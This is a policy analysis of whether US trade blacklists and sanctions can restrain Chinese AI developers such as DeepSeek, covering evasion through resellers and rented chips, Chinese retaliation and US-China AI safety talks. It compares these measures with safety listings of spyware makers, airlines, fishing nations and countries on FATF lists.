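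Resellers would especially weaken a financial sanction on a listed developer. An American AI company would have to close the developer's own accounts, but might not recognise the developer among a reseller's customers. Anthropic faced this problem when it investigated distillation, because the networks involved mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. The government could list the resellers too, but a business with a few staff and no factory is easy to replace. American AI companies can probably do more by detecting and closing the resellers' accounts.

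A company can get round a chip control without using false names by renting computing power. Trump administration officials approached Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, according to a New York Times report that Rogelberg cites. Kessler relayed Lutnick's objection that cancelling the deal would stop a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025, but that list does not stop an American company from renting chips to it.

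The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since restricted large rentals through its remote-access rule and put pressure on the countries that host the data centres. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it promised to monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and named possible consequences, including import restrictions and tighter chip controls. This may encourage governments to inspect data centres more closely, but it could also punish a country like Singapore, which was investigating Megaspeed and says it got little American help.

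Prosecution can deter people who expect to hide behind new companies, because it targets them personally. The joint statement on Megaspeed reported that 17 people had been charged under the Trump administration in six chip-smuggling investigations. But criminal cases are slow and require far more proof than a listing does.

### What still works after a delay

Adding a developer to the Entity List late can still stop its future purchases. The chips it already has will keep working, but it needs more and better ones to train larger models, as well as spare parts and software. Delay gives the developer more time to buy chips and train models. If it stocked up because it expected to be listed, the restriction might have little effect for a year or two.

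A public delay weakens financial sanctions more. OFAC normally gives no warning, but Bessent openly threatened sanctions in July 2026, so any Chinese model maker with US bank accounts has had more than four months to empty them. Even if sanctions froze nothing, they could still block future payments and drive away American customers, which would hurt a developer that sells a hosted service abroad.

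Delay weakens bans on hosted services the least, because the service depends on its developer every day. The government barred Kaspersky's software from its own computers almost seven years before Commerce banned new sales to private customers, and the later ban still ended the company's American business. Commerce could ban a hosted model after a similar delay and still stop most further use, though Americans would have been exposed to its risks for longer and businesses would have more products to rebuild.

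The government has to act before an open-weight model is released, because nothing it does to the developer afterwards affects the copies people have downloaded. Software makers can reduce the danger over time by fixing the weaknesses the model helps attackers find, but attackers have the model in the meantime.

The need to act early conflicts with the need for evidence. Outsiders can easily test an open-weight model, but usually only after its release, when a listing can no longer keep it from spreading. To act sooner, officials would have to rely on the developer's earlier models, intelligence about its training runs or how fast it had been catching up with American developers. BIS's "significant risk" standard may allow a listing on that basis, but the government would be punishing a company for a model that might turn out to be safe, or that the company might have decided not to release.

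## Retaliation, trade bargaining and talks on AI safety

In 2025, the End-User Review Committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held back the entries to avoid friction with Beijing. When Reuters reported this in June 2026, the list had not been updated since October 2025, the longest pause in over a decade, according to Malay Mail.

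### The case against DeepSeek

BIS normally states its grounds in the rule that lists a company, and it has not listed DeepSeek, so it has never set out an official case against it. A senior State Department official gave the fullest version of the case to Reuters in June 2025, saying that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and its suppliers, and tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used chips it acquired lawfully. None of the official's allegations concerned the harm that DeepSeek's models could do if misused.

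The decision to wait seems to have come from the top of BIS. Sputnik's *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, names Jeffrey Kessler as the official who had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025. At least 75 of the companies awaiting listing made advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. The delay also had consequences outside AI, since one source told Reuters that companies flagged but not listed had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland.

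China's foreign ministry repeated its objections to the Entity List when the story came out, but an expert quoted by Global Times called the reported delay "a positive signal" for relations.

The US government has since put pressure on DeepSeek in other ways. On 8 September 2026 three agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. In October the government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). But the seven companies that BIS listed in November, all named in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), do not include DeepSeek.

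DeepSeek may be harder to list because its listing was approved together with those of more than 100 other companies. Publishing all the names at once would be a major escalation, whereas China might treat the listing of one developer as a routine dispute.

### China's own lists

China has built instruments similar to the American ones and has used several against companies that make or study chips and AI products.

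| Instrument | What it does | Case involving chips or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (rules issued in 2020) | Can bar a foreign company from trading with or investing in China | TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, October 2025 |
| Export control list (Export Control Law of 2020) | Forbids supplying the listed company with Chinese dual-use items | Ten US entities, including robotics companies, June 2026 |
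| Countermeasure list (Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021) | Can freeze assets, refuse visas and forbid dealings | Skydio, an American maker of self-flying drones, October 2024 |
| Mineral controls | Require licences for, or ban, exports of a material | Ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States, December 2024 |
| Security reviews | Can keep a product out of important Chinese networks | Micron, an American memory chipmaker, May 2023 |

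China announced the gallium and germanium ban one day after BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, most of them in China's chip industry. Skydio lost its Chinese battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

TechInsights had reportedly found parts from Taiwanese and South Korean companies in Huawei's AI chips, the kind of finding that export-control officials rely on. China then forbade people and organisations in the country to cooperate with the firm or send it information. A laboratory that tested Chinese AI models to gather evidence for a safety list could face the same treatment, although it could still download and test open-weight models.

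Alongside the ten export bans, China's finance ministry responded to the Pentagon's list in June 2026 by barring Chinese government agencies from buying from 46 US companies, including Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, according to China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026). The export bans apply to suppliers in any country that handle Chinese dual-use items, much as US rules apply to American goods abroad. Liao Fan, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said the aim was a "deterrence mechanism" against Washington. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, noted that the measures exempted US-invested companies operating in China, which he took as a sign that Beijing wanted a reversal rather than an escalation.

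In August China retaliated again by tightening controls on drone parts, putting six US entities and several American product-testing companies on its countermeasure list, and opening a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers. The commerce ministry blamed restrictions by the US telecoms regulator and the addition of more than 40 Chinese entities to a US forced-labour import list on 31 July, one day after the two countries' trade negotiators spoke by video. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) quotes the ministry's warning of "further countermeasures" if new restrictions followed.

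China made a forceful exception to this restraint in October 2025, ten days after BIS published the affiliates rule, which would have extended the Entity List to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China already required licences for seven rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. It added five more and claimed control over some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It also said it would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. China's retaliation therefore seems to depend on how many of its companies an American measure affects, although listing a well-known developer such as DeepSeek might provoke a stronger response than the company's size would suggest.

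### The truce

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after their negotiators settled the outline in Kuala Lumpur. The United States halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and suspended the affiliates rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year. China suspended its October rare-earth controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. According to the White House, China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. It had been investigating Nvidia under its competition law since December 2024.

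The published terms did not forbid new Entity List additions, but if Reuters' sources are right about Kessler, BIS treated restraint as part of the bargain. Other parts of the US government still added companies to their own lists, as with the Pentagon's June additions and the forced-labour listings. A company's chance of being listed therefore depended partly on which department ran the list.

Part of the truce has lasted beyond its first year. In September 2026 the two sides discussed extending the Kuala Lumpur arrangement and reached "multiple points of consensus", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They also agreed to start a "Board of Trade" to consider lower tariffs on goods that neither side regards as sensitive. BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule for a short period, so the US can still use the rule in bargaining.

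This kind of bargaining gives a government a reason to approve listings and then hold them back, since it can trade away a threat more easily than a restriction already in force. But it weakens the message to developers. Better or worse conduct by DeepSeek after the 2025 vote would not have changed its position, because the decision depended on relations between the two governments.

### Third countries

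All seven companies in the November 2026 rule are registered outside China, so the direct harm from the listing fell on countries that were not party to the dispute. International Business Times reported that Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, had paid Megaspeed and other companies $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in the region.

Singapore has cooperated with American investigators without adopting American law. Its ministers have said that the country is not obliged to enforce other governments' unilateral export controls, but that it expects companies to take account of them and will not tolerate deception. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. Prosecuting fraud lets Singapore punish smuggling under its own criminal law, but only when someone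 has lied.

After the Megaspeed listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore's investigations were continuing. News reports differ on whether he said the chips had passed through Singapore or had never entered it. In both accounts, his argument was that the chips had not stayed in Singapore, and a government can do little to inspect chips in a data centre abroad.

Malaysia went further by changing its own rules. Since July 2025, it has required anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia, or shipping them through it, to get a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule covers chips leaving the country, so it does not stop a Malaysian data centre from renting computing power to Chinese customers. In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that called on it to match some American security restrictions.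 China's commerce ministry responded that it had "grave concerns".

The case of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how badly a dispute between the United States and China can affect a third country. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia in September 2025. The Dutch government took control of important company decisions the next day, citing poor management and the risk of losing technology. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple but essential chips. China eased the ban after the truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A safety listing would affect fewer factories, but it could similarly disrupt a foreign company that had built its products on the listed developer's hosted model.

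### Do threats of listing harm talks on AI risk?

In July 2026 Reuters reported that threats of listing could damage US-China talks on AI risk. The two presidents had discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May, but had not yet formalised it when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions.

This fear has precedents. At US-China talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Two months later, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Losing the AI talks would also put Washington at a practical disadvantage. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

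The opposing argument is that China will agree to limits only if it has something to lose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broad version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that democracies gain a lead, partly through chip restrictions, and then share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperate, until even their rivals would do better to accept the bargain than to compete. In a September 2026 essay, he called for slowing AI development to improve safety but warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Anthropic's commercial interest aside, his bargain requires China to believe that cooperation would bring relief from the restrictions.

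Events in the autumn of 2026 weaken the claim that threats make talks impossible. On 20 September, 12 days after the three US agencies had accused the six Chinese companies, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for the first AI dialogue. Bessent, who had made the July threat, proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He told reporters that the United States wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

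Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two sides agreed to set up an incident channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

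In October, China's commerce ministry protested against the federal ban on Chinese AI products and the sanctions over Google's trade secrets. In the same statement, it urged Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue. Xinhua did not report any threat to leave the dialogue.

This sequence does not prove that pressure brought China into the talks, because the idea of a dialogue came before the July threat and the September accusations. China also had other reasons to keep talking, including tariffs. The talks may have survived partly because the negotiators avoided the hardest subject. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they left chip export controls out of the September meeting. But they held the AI dialogue within the wider trade consultations, so a breakdown over tariffs or listings could still end it too.

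Researchers disagree about how much trust the talks need. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, thinks the talks will produce substance only after the two sides trust each other, and that China sees America's "zero sum" approach as the main obstacle. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, argues that an incident channel requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the channel would be easy to set up but questions whether the two governments would use it well. He also notes that the arrangement leaves out companies. Lim and Kok (2026), who interviewed all three for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in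 Belgrade.

Sun is probably right about a simple warning line, but Chen's point becomes stronger as the agenda widens. On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). To discuss such assessments usefully, each side would have to reveal something about what its models can do and where their safeguards fail.

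A Chinese developer that disclosed a dangerous result could give BIS a reason to add it to the Entity List, since listing requires only a significant risk to US interests. The incident channel has the same problem, because a prompt warning about an escaped or stolen model is also an admission. The United States could reduce this problem by promising not to use a warning as grounds for listing, while keeping the right to act on evidence it found elsewhere. Aviation regulators use similar protections to encourage pilots to report mistakes. China would have to give American developers the same protection from its own lists.

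Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These questions were still unsettled in mid-November. The next round of U.S.-China AI talks was due on 17 November, two days before the remote-access rule took effect and six days before BIS listed Apex and Megaspeed.

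### Does cutting companies off speed up substitution?

Another objection to blacklists is that they push China to replace American technology, which weakens later restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US chip controls a failure in May 2025, saying that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent and that the controls had spurred on Chinese rivals. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so Huang has a commercial interest in making this argument.

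BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and tightened the restrictions in 2020. The company's revenue fell by almost 29 per cent in 2021, but by 2024 it had recovered most of the loss. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made in China on a 7-nanometre process, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reached in 2018. The listing hurt Huawei badly for several years and gave it a strong reason to develop its own chips, which it now sells to Chinese AI developers.

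Chinese chips still cannot fully replace Nvidia's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into repeated technical problems and returned to Nvidia's for training. Progress followed in January 2026, a year after Zhipu was blacklisted, when the company released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware, though the model was far smaller than its flagships. Moonshot's forecast of much slower releases without overseas computing is stronger evidence of how far domestic supply falls short, since the company would hardly expect that if it could get enough good chips at home.

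The effect of American restrictions is hard to separate from that of China's own policy. In 2015, four years before the Huawei listing, Beijing set targets for making more of its own chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China and could legally sell there. Withholding a listing would not persuade a government with that policy to depend on American suppliers.

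Withholding a listing can even help China replace imports with its own products. BIS held back the listing of CXMT along with that of DeepSeek. CXMT makes memory chips and is trying to produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. While it stays off the Entity List, it can buy American equipment and parts that other rules do not restrict, and use them to build a domestic supply.

Listing a model developer would probably do less to encourage the switch to domestic chips than listing a chipmaker, because general controls already give every Chinese developer a reason to look for them. A listing could still affect software. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips, and adapting them to Huawei's takes skilled work. A listed developer has more reason to do that work, and if it publishes the results, its unlisted rivals can use them too.

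## What happened when lists were used for safety in other industries

In November 2021 BIS put two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru, on the Entity List because governments had used their products against journalists, activists and officials. Spyware gives its operator secret access to someone else's phone or computer. Of the industries outside AI, the spyware industry most resembles a hosted AI service, because the maker sells a powerful program and the customer chooses the targets. Aviation, fishing and financial authorities have also kept safety lists, in which they mostly judge countries.

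| List | Who is listed | Test | Warning | What ends the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spyware listings | Companies and their managers | Conduct contrary to US security or foreign policy, or harmful cyber activity from abroad | None | Officials accept that the target has changed |
| US aviation ratings | Countries | Whether the aviation regulator meets international standards | Talks after an audit | A new assessment |
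| EU Air Safety List | Airlines, often all those of one country | Whether the airline and its regulator meet international standards | A chance to comment and a hearing | Evidence that the faults are fixed |
| EU fishing cards | Countries | Whether the government meets its duties to stop illegal fishing | Yellow card | The European Commission accepts the reforms |
| Financial Action Task Force lists | Countries | Ratings from a review by other countries' experts | Usually a year to improve | A completed action plan, checked on site |

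### NSO Group and Candiru

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) accused both companies of supplying spyware to governments that used it "to maliciously target" people such as academics and embassy workers. Both entries carried a presumption of denial, like Zhipu's, and the announcement did not specify what the companies would have to change to be removed.

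NSO, which makes the Pegasus spyware, lost money for years after the listing before it roughly broke even, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. Besides the listing, NSO had to deal with about $500 million in debt to its lenders, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37 in the same month as the listing.

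In late 2025, American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought NSO. They made David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, its chairman and planned to seek NSO's removal from the list, according to Globes' *NSO appoints ex-US Ambassador David Friedman as chair*. Removal would make it easier for NSO to sell to US agencies and buy American equipment. NSO then published a transparency report that named none of the countries where it operates. Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now said in TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* that spyware companies had changed their names and leaders before, "but the abuses continue".

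A dispute in Poland shows how hard it would be to verify that NSO has changed. On 2 December 2026 Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that NSO "had full access" to what a previous Polish government had collected by using Pegasus on its opponents. NSO has long denied having such access. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, quotes Amnesty International as saying that NSO runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitors customers' systems, and that no independent audit exists. NSO could probably detect and stop some misuse if Amnesty is right, but can do little more than choose its customers carefully if its own account is true. Officials deciding whether to delist the company would need to know which account is correct.

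The American fund Integrity Partners agreed to pay up to $30 million for Candiru's assets and moved them, with all the employees, to a new company that was not blacklisted, according to Calcalist's *Blacklisted spyware firm Candiru acquired by Integrity Partners in $30 million deal*. The low price reflected a steep decline in business, which Calcalist attributes to the American restrictions and the loss of export licences. But the spyware stayed in use. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* identifies systems that were active until November 2024, three years after the listing, and were very probably run for a customer in Indonesia.

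The listings did not deter American investors either. In *Mythical Beasts*, Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) tracked 561 companies, investors and individuals in the spyware trade and found that the number of US-based investors rose from 11 to 31 in 2024. The Entity List does not forbid investment, so an American fund could invest in Candiru, which they call a "critical enforcement gap". Lawfare has published the opposing argument that American investment gives Washington more leverage over spyware companies. NSO will be a good test of this argument because its new owners want something that BIS can refuse.

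American politicians still seek to use trade blacklists. In September 2026, two Democratic senators and a Republican congressman asked the Commerce Department to add three Indian hack-for-hire companies to its list, according to SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026). The three include Sunkissed Organic Farms, formerly called Appin.

### Sandvine and Intellexa

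Sandvine's case is the best evidence that a listing can reform a technology company. The Canadian company sells deep packet inspection tools, which let network operators examine and sort internet traffic. BIS listed it in February 2024, saying Egypt had used its products to block news sites and target activists (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS removed it from the list eight months later.

In those months Sandvine replaced its leadership, set up an ethics committee to vet business decisions and left 32 non-democratic countries, with another 24 to follow, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). Sandvine had no published checklist to follow. Its law firm, Paul, Weiss, helped it identify changes to make and argued its case to officials.

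Sandvine could afford to give up those markets because most of its products have ordinary uses, such as managing traffic for internet providers in democracies. NSO sells only surveillance tools to governments, so it would lose far more of its business by making a comparable promise.

It is less certain that the reforms will last. BIS delisted Sandvine before the company had left the last 24 countries and promised to "closely monitor" the rest, but did not announce a deadline or an outside audit. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the changes while warning against making this a precedent for premature delisting. BIS gave up some of its leverage by acting early, although it could list Sandvine again.

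Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, had much less reason to cooperate. It is a group of companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary, North Macedonia and elsewhere. BIS listed four of them in July 2023 for trafficking in tools for breaking into computers. In March 2024 OFAC froze the US assets of Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, a manager and five companies, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024). OFAC added five more people and another company that September, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury hits Predator spyware makers with more sanctions*.

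Intellexa kept selling Predator between the two rounds of sanctions, and researchers found signs of new customers in Angola, Madagascar and other countries. Use of Predator seemed to slow in 2025, but it continued in Iraq and probably Pakistan, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. The slowdown is uncertain, because Intellexa had changed how it named its web domains and may have become harder to find. Google's security researchers concluded in December 2025 that Intellexa had "adapted, evaded restrictions" and kept selling.

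Later that month OFAC delisted three of the seven people. The official explanation was that they had separated themselves from the group (Apostol, 2025, *U.S. Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Executives Previously Linked to the Intellexa Company*). That would be a sound reason, since sanctions on individuals are meant to make them leave. But OFAC did not publish the evidence, so other Intellexa managers could not learn from the decision what they would have to do or prove to get off the list themselves. Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) complained that OFAC had acted without answering a bipartisan request for a briefing, and pointed out that one of the three had owned the company with the rights to distribute Predator.

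### Aviation ratings and bans

Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation regulators instead of inspecting every foreign airline. Its experts check whether a country's regulator meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, on matters such as inspector training and airline licensing. If the regulator falls short, the FAA rates it Category 2. The country's airlines may then keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

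The time countries spend in Category 2 varies widely. India regained the top rating in 15 months, Mexico in 28 and Malaysia in just under three years. Thailand took more than nine years, from December 2015 to April 2025. Mexico had an incentive to hurry because, after its downgrade in May 2021, American airlines could add flights on routes where Mexican airlines could not. It changed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023. American airlines' advantage also exposes the ratings to suspicion, because a strict FAA decision helps them whether or not that is the intent.

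The EU created a public list of banned airlines in 2006, after crashes in 2004 and 2005 killed hundreds of people, many of them French. Experts from the member states advise the European Commission, which considers inspections at European airports, accident records and the quality of the airline's home regulator. In June 2026 the list banned 154 airlines outright (Euronews, *EU Air Safety List update*, 2026), down from 169 a year earlier (Passport News, 2026).

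Most airlines on the EU's list of banned carriers are there because of their country's regulator. Of the 169 airlines on the list in June 2025, 142 came from 17 countries whose oversight the EU considered inadequate, 22 were Russian, and five were banned for their own failings. A well-run airline in one of the 17 countries has to persuade the European Commission to make an exception or wait for its government to improve its oversight.

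Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the first EU Air Safety List in 2006 and stayed on it until June 2026, when the Commission removed them in recognition of better oversight (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). Shortly before, the Kyrgyz regulator had suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven (ch-aviation, 2026). The list is meant to bring about changes such as the closing of weak airlines, but the 20-year wait suggests that a ban does little to help a poor country build a competent regulator.

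The EU's list of banned airlines influences passengers. In an EU survey, 75 per cent of respondents trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence, and only 8 per cent would book a flight on a listed airline, according to Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety*. People do not always do what they tell pollsters they would, and only 12 per cent check the list before flying. This matters less for a ban than for a watchlist, because a banned airline cannot fly to Europe whether or not anyone reads the list.

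The effect of the EU's airline blacklist on safety is hard to measure because flying became safer worldwide after 2006, including in countries that the EU never listed. The ban protects people flying to and from Europe, but a Congolese passenger on a domestic flight still depends on the same airline and regulator as before.

African airlines have complained that the EU's blacklist is biased. Twelve of the 17 countries under nationwide bans in June 2025 were African, and the African Airlines Association has argued that the real beneficiaries are the European airlines that dominate routes to the continent. The numbers alone do not prove bias, since some of those countries also did badly in UN audits. But the EU could answer the complaint better if it published its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to compare similar airlines from different regions.

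### Yellow and red cards for fishing

The EU is one of the world's largest importers of fish. Since 2010 it has required imported catches to have a certificate from the country where the fishing boat is registered, stating that the catch was legal. If the European Commission finds a government failing to control its fleet or its ports, it issues a yellow card, which has no direct effect on trade. The Commission then negotiates reforms and sends officials to check on them. If the country does not improve, it gets a red card, and the EU stops importing fish caught by its boats.

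The Commission issued its first eight yellow cards in November 2012. It withdrew those of Fiji, Panama, Togo and Vanuatu within two years because those countries had improved. The other four countries lost access to the EU market. Belize regained it after nine months, Sri Lanka after about a year and a half, and Guinea after two and a half years. Cambodia was still under the ban in 2025.

Half of the countries made enough changes at the warning stage to avoid a ban, and three of the other four made enough changes only after being banned. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU bodies perform, judged in 2022 that the cards had been useful in prompting reforms. Its evidence is more about laws and controls than about the amount of illegal fishing, which nobody can measure well.

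Larger exporters have also responded. The Philippines got rid of its yellow card in ten months. Thailand took 45 months, during which it passed a new fisheries law, put tracking devices on its larger boats and began inspecting them whenever they left or entered port. Its fish could still enter the EU throughout, so consumers there may have kept buying illegally caught fish while Thailand made these changes.

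Some of the improvement faded after the Commission withdrew its yellow cards. Ghana and Panama both later received second ones. In December 2024, Thailand's lower house voted to loosen parts of the fisheries law, almost six years after the country's card was lifted.

The reforms can also hurt people who did not cause the problem. *Collateral damage?* (Song et al., 2020) argues that campaigns against illegal fishing tend to group small-scale fishers, whose catches often go unreported, with industrial fleets that break the law. Thailand's new law, for instance, confined small-scale fishers to coastal waters.

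The accusation of bias is stronger here than in aviation. China has the world's largest distant-water fleet and ranked worst in successive editions of the IUU Fishing Index, which ranks countries by their exposure and response to illegal fishing. The EU has never given China a card, although it gave one to Taiwan. China also processes much of the fish that Europeans eat, so a red card would be expensive for the EU. Several countries that did get red cards, such as Comoros and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, sell very little to the EU.

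### The grey and black lists in finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries review each country against FATF's 40 recommendations and rate 11 outcomes, such as whether the police seize criminals' money in practice. A country with poor ratings usually has a year to improve. If it does not, FATF agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on its grey list.

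The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks check it and treat payments to and from listed countries as riskier. FATF puts the worst cases on a black list and calls on its members to take countermeasures. In October 2025, 20 countries and territories were on the grey list, and North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the black list.

Most countries leave the grey list in two or three years. The United Arab Emirates took 23 months, and South Africa and Turkey each took 32. Before a country can leave, it must complete its action plan, and a FATF team must visit to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last.

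Researchers have studied the effects of these lists more closely than those of the other lists in the table.

| Study | What it compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Julia Morse (2019), *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* | Laws in listed and unlisted countries | Listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime |
| Kida and Paetzold (2021), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* | 89 emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP |
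| Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* | Payment messages between banks | Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments, but sent as many as before |
| Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* | Bank flows to listed offshore centres | On average, no clear loss from the stigma |

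Morse, a political scientist, found that banks and investors do much of the enforcing. Kida and Paetzold's estimate for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is very large. Part of it may reflect other troubles at the same time, since countries with weak institutions are more likely both to be listed and to lose investors. Even a much smaller effect would be serious for a poor country. The fall in incoming payments is also worrying because those payments can include wages that migrants send home to their families.

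Better laws have not reliably led to better results. In a 2022 review of its standards, FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but many applied them poorly. A government under pressure can pass a law in months but may need years to train the investigators and judges who apply it.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has accepted part of the complaint about poor countries. In October 2024 it decided to focus its reviews on FATF members, rich countries, and countries with large financial sectors. It will normally review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and will give them up to two years to improve before listing them.

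Pakistan's case raised doubts about whether FATF applies its exit rule consistently. The country went on the grey list in June 2018 with a plan of 27 items. By June 2021 it had completed 26, but FATF had given it a second plan with seven more, based on a newer review. India's foreign minister then told members of his party that India had helped to keep Pakistan on the list. Pakistan finished all 34 items and left the list in October 2022. The second plan may well have been justified, but boasts like the minister's make it easy for a listed country to dismiss the process as politics.

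### What the better lists have in common

The lists that led to the most reform by their targets usually have a published standard, a warning stage, inspections and a defined way off the list. The cases provide stronger evidence for the effect of some of these features than for others.

The fishing cards provide the best evidence for warnings, since half of the first group of countries reformed without losing a day of trade. But a warning is not essential, because Sandvine changed faster than any of those countries after BIS listed it without one. Like Fiji and the Philippines, Sandvine had a lawful business that it could keep by cooperating. A warning would have done little against Intellexa, which kept selling through two rounds of sanctions.

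The case for inspections is the strongest. FATF and the Commission can send people to see whether a regulator is doing its job, which gives them some basis for deciding whether to lift a restriction. American officials had to judge Sandvine partly on its promises, and they have no published audit of NSO. Inspectors can also tell a real reform from a new law that nobody enforces, which is a common problem according to FATF's own figures.

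A published standard and a defined exit seem to matter more for a list's fairness than for how quickly it works. FATF published its first list in June 2000, only four months after setting out its criteria, and most of the places it reviewed were not members and had no vote. Even so, all 23 countries and territories it named in 2000 and 2001 had changed their laws and left the list by 2006. But the IMF and many of its member countries objected to the process, and FATF stopped adding names in 2002. It later built its current, slower system, which uses peer reviews and agreed action plans.

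Two factors outside the lister's procedure explain much of the difference between targets. The first is how much the target needs the market or banks behind the list. Cambodia received the same warning as Fiji and could have had it lifted the same way, but did not reform enough. North Korea has little legitimate finance left to lose. The second is whether the target can comply. Kyrgyzstan had strong reasons to want its airlines back in Europe, but getting them back still took two decades.

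Listing a country also prevents an evasion that is easy for companies. Candiru's staff could move to a new employer, but Thailand had no equivalent way to escape its yellow card. Individual fishing boats can still switch to another country's flag. However, listing a country penalizes careful airlines and honest fishers along with careless ones, as it did for years in Kyrgyzstan and Sri Lanka.

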